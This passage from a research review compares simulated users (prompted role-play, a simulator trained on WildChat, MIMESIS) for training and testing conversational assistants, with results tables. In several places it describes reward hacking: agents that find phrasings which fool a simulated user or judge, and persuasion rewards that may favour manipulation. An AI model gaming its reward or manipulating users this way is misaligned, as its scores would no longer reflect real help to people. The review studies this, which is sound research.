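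An agent is also more likely to exploit a simulator's flaws in training than in testing. A test runs a fixed agent through a limited number of conversations, so the agent finds a flaw only by accident. Reinforcement learning may run 100,000 conversations. If some odd phrasing makes the simulated user agree, the agent will probably find it and repeat it, even if no person would agree. In a mild case, Deng and colleagues' clarifier learned to ask its cooperative user vague questions.

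### The case against prompted training partners

Jessy Lin and Nicholas Tomlin argue in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* that prompting a model to play the user works poorly for training, partly because the model already has expert knowledge. A model playing a beginner in linear algebra understands any explanation at once, and may even correct the teacher or prove a graduate-level theorem. A tutor trained with this simulated student gets the same reward for a bad explanation as for a good one.

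The other reason is that a simulated user's behaviour is narrow. A simulated patient tells the doctor every relevant fact in its prompt. A simulated shopper accepts the first reasonable espresso machine because it doesn't take the weekly cleaning into account. An agent can satisfy both without finding out much about them.

Lin and Tomlin don't expect smaller models to help, because their limitations differ from people's. They are also sceptical of rules such as telling the patient not to mention a symptom unless asked. They argue that writing such rules by hand doesn't scale and is not much better than telling the doctor to ask more questions. They base their argument on example conversations and earlier work with games, rather than on a training experiment of their own.

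### Four simulated users and one training method

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of one assistant with four different simulated users and kept everything else the same.

All four simulated users were built on Qwen2.5-14B, and three were role-played. The basic version was prompted with the user's general aim and instructions to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes. The second took its opening message from a real WildChat user and improvised the rest. The third also had a persona, drawn at random from a small set based on Shim and colleagues' difficult users. The fourth was a trained simulator, fine-tuned on the user messages in about 269,000 WildChat conversations, much like UserLM. It also began with real opening messages.

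The assistant was a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. After each conversation of up to five user messages, two judge models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.1, scored the assistant from 0 to 10 on how well it had served the user's aim. The judges, unlike the assistant, had access to this aim. GRPO used the average of their scores as the reward.

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the assistants' help. Participants chose a topic and exchanged at least five messages with two assistants, whose replies appeared side by side without names. Each time, they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from it. In these results, a tie counts as half a win:

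| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-play, against the initial assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the trained simulator, against the initial assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the trained simulator, against trained with basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic role-played user made no difference that people could detect. People tended to prefer the assistant that learned from the trained simulator over the initial assistant, though they still preferred the initial one about four times in ten. Participants often described the simulator-trained assistant as personal and attentive to context, but some found its responses too long or too literary when they wanted something short. They often found the assistant trained with basic role-play thorough but stiff and heavy on bullet points.

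Because every conversation continued from the preferred reply, each assistant often had to build on the other's work. The study therefore measures which reply people liked at each step, not which assistant would have written the better blog post on its own.

### What real openings, personas and size added

The two trained assistants in the human study had practised on later messages that differed in realism, and only one had practised on real openings. Suh and colleagues' results on WildBench help to separate the effects of these two differences. WildBench has 1,024 real conversations from WildChat, none of which the researchers used in training. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and three other judge models check it against about 11 requirements.

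| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the initial assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Trained simulator with real openings | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real openings account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between basic role-play and the trained simulator, so they may also explain part of its advantage with people. Personas added only 1.1 points. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained without them 51.0% of the time, which is within the margin of error. Human training data brought the largest gain, 3.8 points over the best role-played version.

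A larger role-played simulator didn't produce a significantly better assistant. When the simulator was given personas and real openings, the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 met 59.2% of requirements, compared with 57.7% for the one trained with the original 14-billion-parameter model. Larger trained simulators did produce better assistants, which met 60.7% of requirements at 7 billion parameters, 61.5% at 14 billion and 64.8% at 32 billion, although only the increase from 14 to 32 billion was clearly larger than chance. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger general model writes more fluently but no more like a person, while a larger trained simulator reproduces human messages more accurately.

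The choice of simulator mattered most on open-ended tasks. The assistant trained with the trained simulator met more requirements than the one trained with basic role-play in creative writing (by 12.9 points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). There was no significant difference in maths and coding, where success depends mainly on getting the answer right. Practice with simulated users doesn't seem to have improved the assistant's maths.

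*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* also reports that simulators trained on WildChat produced better assistants than prompted simulators did. Its simulators privately rate each reply from 1 to 5 before writing the next message, and the rating can serve as the reward. Real users' messages alone would give a sparse signal, since a model that labelled them found criticism in about 14% and praise in about 1%. Training with the ratings matched the results of using separate judges, with less than half the computation. However, the same model then supplies both the conversation and the ratings, so an agent that learns to fool it gets a more favourable conversation as well as higher ratings.

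### Tests with unfamiliar simulated users

An assistant may do well with the simulated user it trained with because it has learned that simulator's habits. To check this, Suh and colleagues tested every assistant with every simulated user. They also added a second trained simulator, based on later WildChat conversations with different assistants, that wasn't used to train the assistants. The table gives judge scores out of 100. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to please.

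| Tested with | Initial assistant | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with openings and personas | Trained with the trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Trained simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second trained simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the basic role-played user would find the three assistants almost equally good. With the second trained simulator, however, the assistant trained on basic role-play trailed by nearly ten points. In a related comparison, the assistant trained with role-play and real openings fell further behind as conversations with the trained simulator went on, while the gap stayed about the same with a role-played user.

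Suh and colleagues suggest that tests with unfamiliar simulators can substitute for tests with people. Those tests ranked the assistants correctly here, but they overstated one assistant's gains. With the second trained simulator, the assistant trained with basic role-play scored 12 points higher than the initial one, while people saw no improvement. This is likely because the scores came from the same two judges that supplied the training reward. Changing the simulated user shows whether an assistant has overfitted to one simulator, but not whether it has overfitted to the judges. The human study covered only writing tasks, which may also explain part of the discrepancy.

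### How far these results reach

In the same experiment, Suh and colleagues trained another assistant without simulated users. It learned to write single replies to real, recorded conversations, with the same judges and algorithm. On WildBench it met 61.0% of requirements, compared with 61.5% for the assistant trained with the trained simulator, and it beat all three assistants trained with role-play. This method has an advantage on WildBench, which also tests single replies to recorded conversations. In simulated conversations of several turns, the assistant trained with the trained simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. People never compared the two assistants, so it remains uncertain whether simulation was worth the extra effort here.

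The assistants had only 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models most people use, and a stronger assistant might gain less from the training. All the conversations were in English. Each assistant was trained only once with each simulator, so the margins of error don't include variation between runs, which reached 6.1 points in Bao and colleagues' booking tasks. The results came out in the same order with the smaller assistant, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

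The trained simulator also can't simply replace the simulated customer in τ-bench. It learned to write from a one-sentence goal, and Suh and colleagues expect it to struggle with the long instructions that τ-bench tasks require.

### MIMESIS and 13 difficult behaviours

Suh and colleagues' trained simulator picks up difficult behaviour only by imitating logs. *MIMESIS* rewards it directly. Its researchers began with ThoughtTrace, a set of 2,155 conversations in which people reported why they had written each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. GPT-5.6 searched these conversations for uncooperative behaviour and grouped what it found into 13 kinds:

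| Behaviour | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Hidden criteria | Judges the answer by a standard they never stated |
| Shifting goalposts | Adds requirements once the agent has made progress |
| Not clarifying | Ignores a clarifying question or answers only part of it |
| Persistence | Keeps asking for something the agent has said is impossible |
| Blaming | Leaves something out, then faults the agent for not guessing it |
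| Switching | Starts a new task before finishing the last |
| Stacking restrictions | Rules out the options that the agent's solution needs |
| False premise | States something untrue as fact |
| Impatient pressure | Complains without saying what is wrong |
| Abandonment | Drops a request before the agent has resolved it |
| Self-contradiction | Contradicts an earlier statement without noticing |
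| Overloading | Packs many requests into one message |
| Belittling | Insults the agent or makes entitled demands |

Hidden criteria were the most common, with 285 instances compared with 94 for shifting goalposts. A simulator that learns only from people's messages would have trouble learning these criteria, because they often appear only in what people reported thinking.

The simulator, a nine-billion-parameter model, first learned from 21.2 million examples of human conversation and from the thoughts in ThoughtTrace. It then practised the 13 behaviours in customer-service scenarios, alongside other simulation tasks. A judge scored each conversation from 0 to 1 for whether the behaviour appeared ($e$), whether it came at a fitting moment ($p$), how natural it was ($n$) and whether the user stayed consistent with the task ($c$). The reward was

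$$r = \frac{2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c}{5}.$$

For example, a simulated Rossi who has to show impatience would earn a reward of 1 if he snapped at the agent after its third failed search and everything else was perfect. If he snapped in his opening message, before the agent had done anything, he could lose all the marks for timing and earn only 0.7. The reward is halved if he announces the behaviour instead of showing it, with a line like "as a frustrated customer, I will now...". The simulator did this in 41% of its conversations at the start of training, but had largely stopped after 50 steps. A third of the scenarios called for no difficult behaviour, and in these the simulator remained cooperative.

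#### What the agents gained

The researchers trained a Qwen3-8B agent on five kinds of task, once with GPT-5.5 as the user and once with MIMESIS. They then tested both versions on those tasks and three new kinds, with nine simulated users not used in training. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for the one trained with GPT-5.5, and scored higher with all nine users.

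A third agent also received coaching. After the simulated user responded, a coaching model read its private thoughts and next message and wrote a note on how the agent could have done better. A copy of the agent then read the note and estimated how probable each word of the original reply $y$ was. With $H$ for the conversation and $h$ for the note, each word received the weight

$$g = \sigma\big(5\,[\log \pi(y \mid H, h) - \log \pi(y \mid H)]\big),$$

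where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A word that the note makes twice as probable gets a weight of 0.97, and one that it makes half as probable gets 0.03. Training then reinforces the words in proportion to their weights, in addition to the usual reward. This raised the average to 31.1.

The improvement varied greatly between tasks. Averaging the published scores over the nine simulated users gives:

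| Tasks | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight kinds | 18.5 | 26.1 | 29.5 | 31.1 |
| τ-bench | 2.4 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| Travel planning | 6.4 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| FunctionGym | 1.0 | 6.3 | 20.5 | 17.0 |

On τ-bench, the test closest to Rossi's exchange, MIMESIS was only 1.5 points better than GPT-5.5, and coaching removed most of that difference. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with five of the nine users, equally well with two and worse with two.

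The 13 behaviours may not explain the improvement. Training the simulator on them made it more like people, raising its score on five parts of the User-Sim Index from 73.9 to 80.2. But the researchers didn't train an agent with a version of MIMESIS that hadn't been trained on them. GPT-5.5 and MIMESIS differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate one cause, which Suh and colleagues' design could do.

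The simulator can also overdo a trait. In one τ-bench task, the customer guards his privacy and wants a cheaper desk lamp. The human participant asked why the agent needed his name and ZIP code, then gave them. GPT-5.5 gave both straight away. MIMESIS kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer. No agent could have completed the exchange without breaking the shop's identity rule. If every attempt at a task ends this way, the task provides no training signal for GRPO.

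No people tested the agents. The nine simulated users may share habits that people lack. Mehri and colleagues found such shared habits in many of the simulators they compared. One of the training tasks rewards the agent for changing the user's mind, and the researchers acknowledge that such rewards can favour manipulation.

### How well the argument against prompting holds up

Suh and colleagues' human study supports Lin and Tomlin's conclusion about ordinary role-play, and the lack of a clear benefit from larger role-played simulators is consistent with it. Lin and Tomlin's reasons for the conclusion have been tested less. None of these experiments trained a tutor, so nobody has shown that expert knowledge makes a prompted student a bad partner. The trained simulator produced a better assistant than the prompted one did, even though it has no more personal interest in an espresso machine.

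Other results show that prompting can work. In the MIMESIS experiment, practice with GPT-5.5 produced more than two-thirds of the gain from practice with MIMESIS, at least when other models played the user. More importantly, the assistant in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* asked questions that also helped real people, even though it had practised with a model prompted to answer only what it was asked, the kind of rule that Lin and Tomlin doubted. The method needed no human conversations, only detailed descriptions of images.

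Prompting probably worked in the image study because the task depended on one user behaviour, leaving out details, and the reward checked whether the assistant had recovered each detail. Suh and colleagues' assistants had to handle whatever users might do next, and were rewarded according to a judge's general impression. This difference fits Lin and Tomlin's suggestion that "partial models", which simulate only the behaviours important to a task, may be enough. A simulator trained on human messages might have done better still, but the image study didn't include one.

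Few training studies test their agents on people. The preliminary human study of UserRL, the training method that MIMESIS builds on, had only five participants.

### Several simulators, and simulators that keep up

Training an agent with a variety of simulated users should make it harder for the agent to overfit to one of them, but the evidence so far is weak. Suh and colleagues' personas added little on WildBench, though they helped more in tests with the trained simulators. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, the agent trained on a mixture of personas completed more tasks with people, but the difference could be due to chance. None of these experiments trained one agent with several different models as the user.

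Choosing a single stronger model to simulate users isn't a dependable alternative. In an exploratory test, Bao and colleagues trained one agent with a 20-billion-parameter simulated user and another with a 120-billion-parameter one. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, but after eight passes the order had reversed.

Even a simulator trained on human messages can become less realistic as the assistant it trains improves. Suh and colleagues' simulator learned how people replied to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. As the new assistant's replies become less like ChatGPT's, that training data becomes less relevant, and the assistant may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Suh and colleagues propose starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and simulating only a few turns. But a clarifying question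 may help only several turns later, so an assistant trained this way might never learn to ask it. They also propose having people talk to the partly trained assistant from time to time and retraining the simulator on those conversations, though this requires some of the human participation that simulation was meant to avoid.
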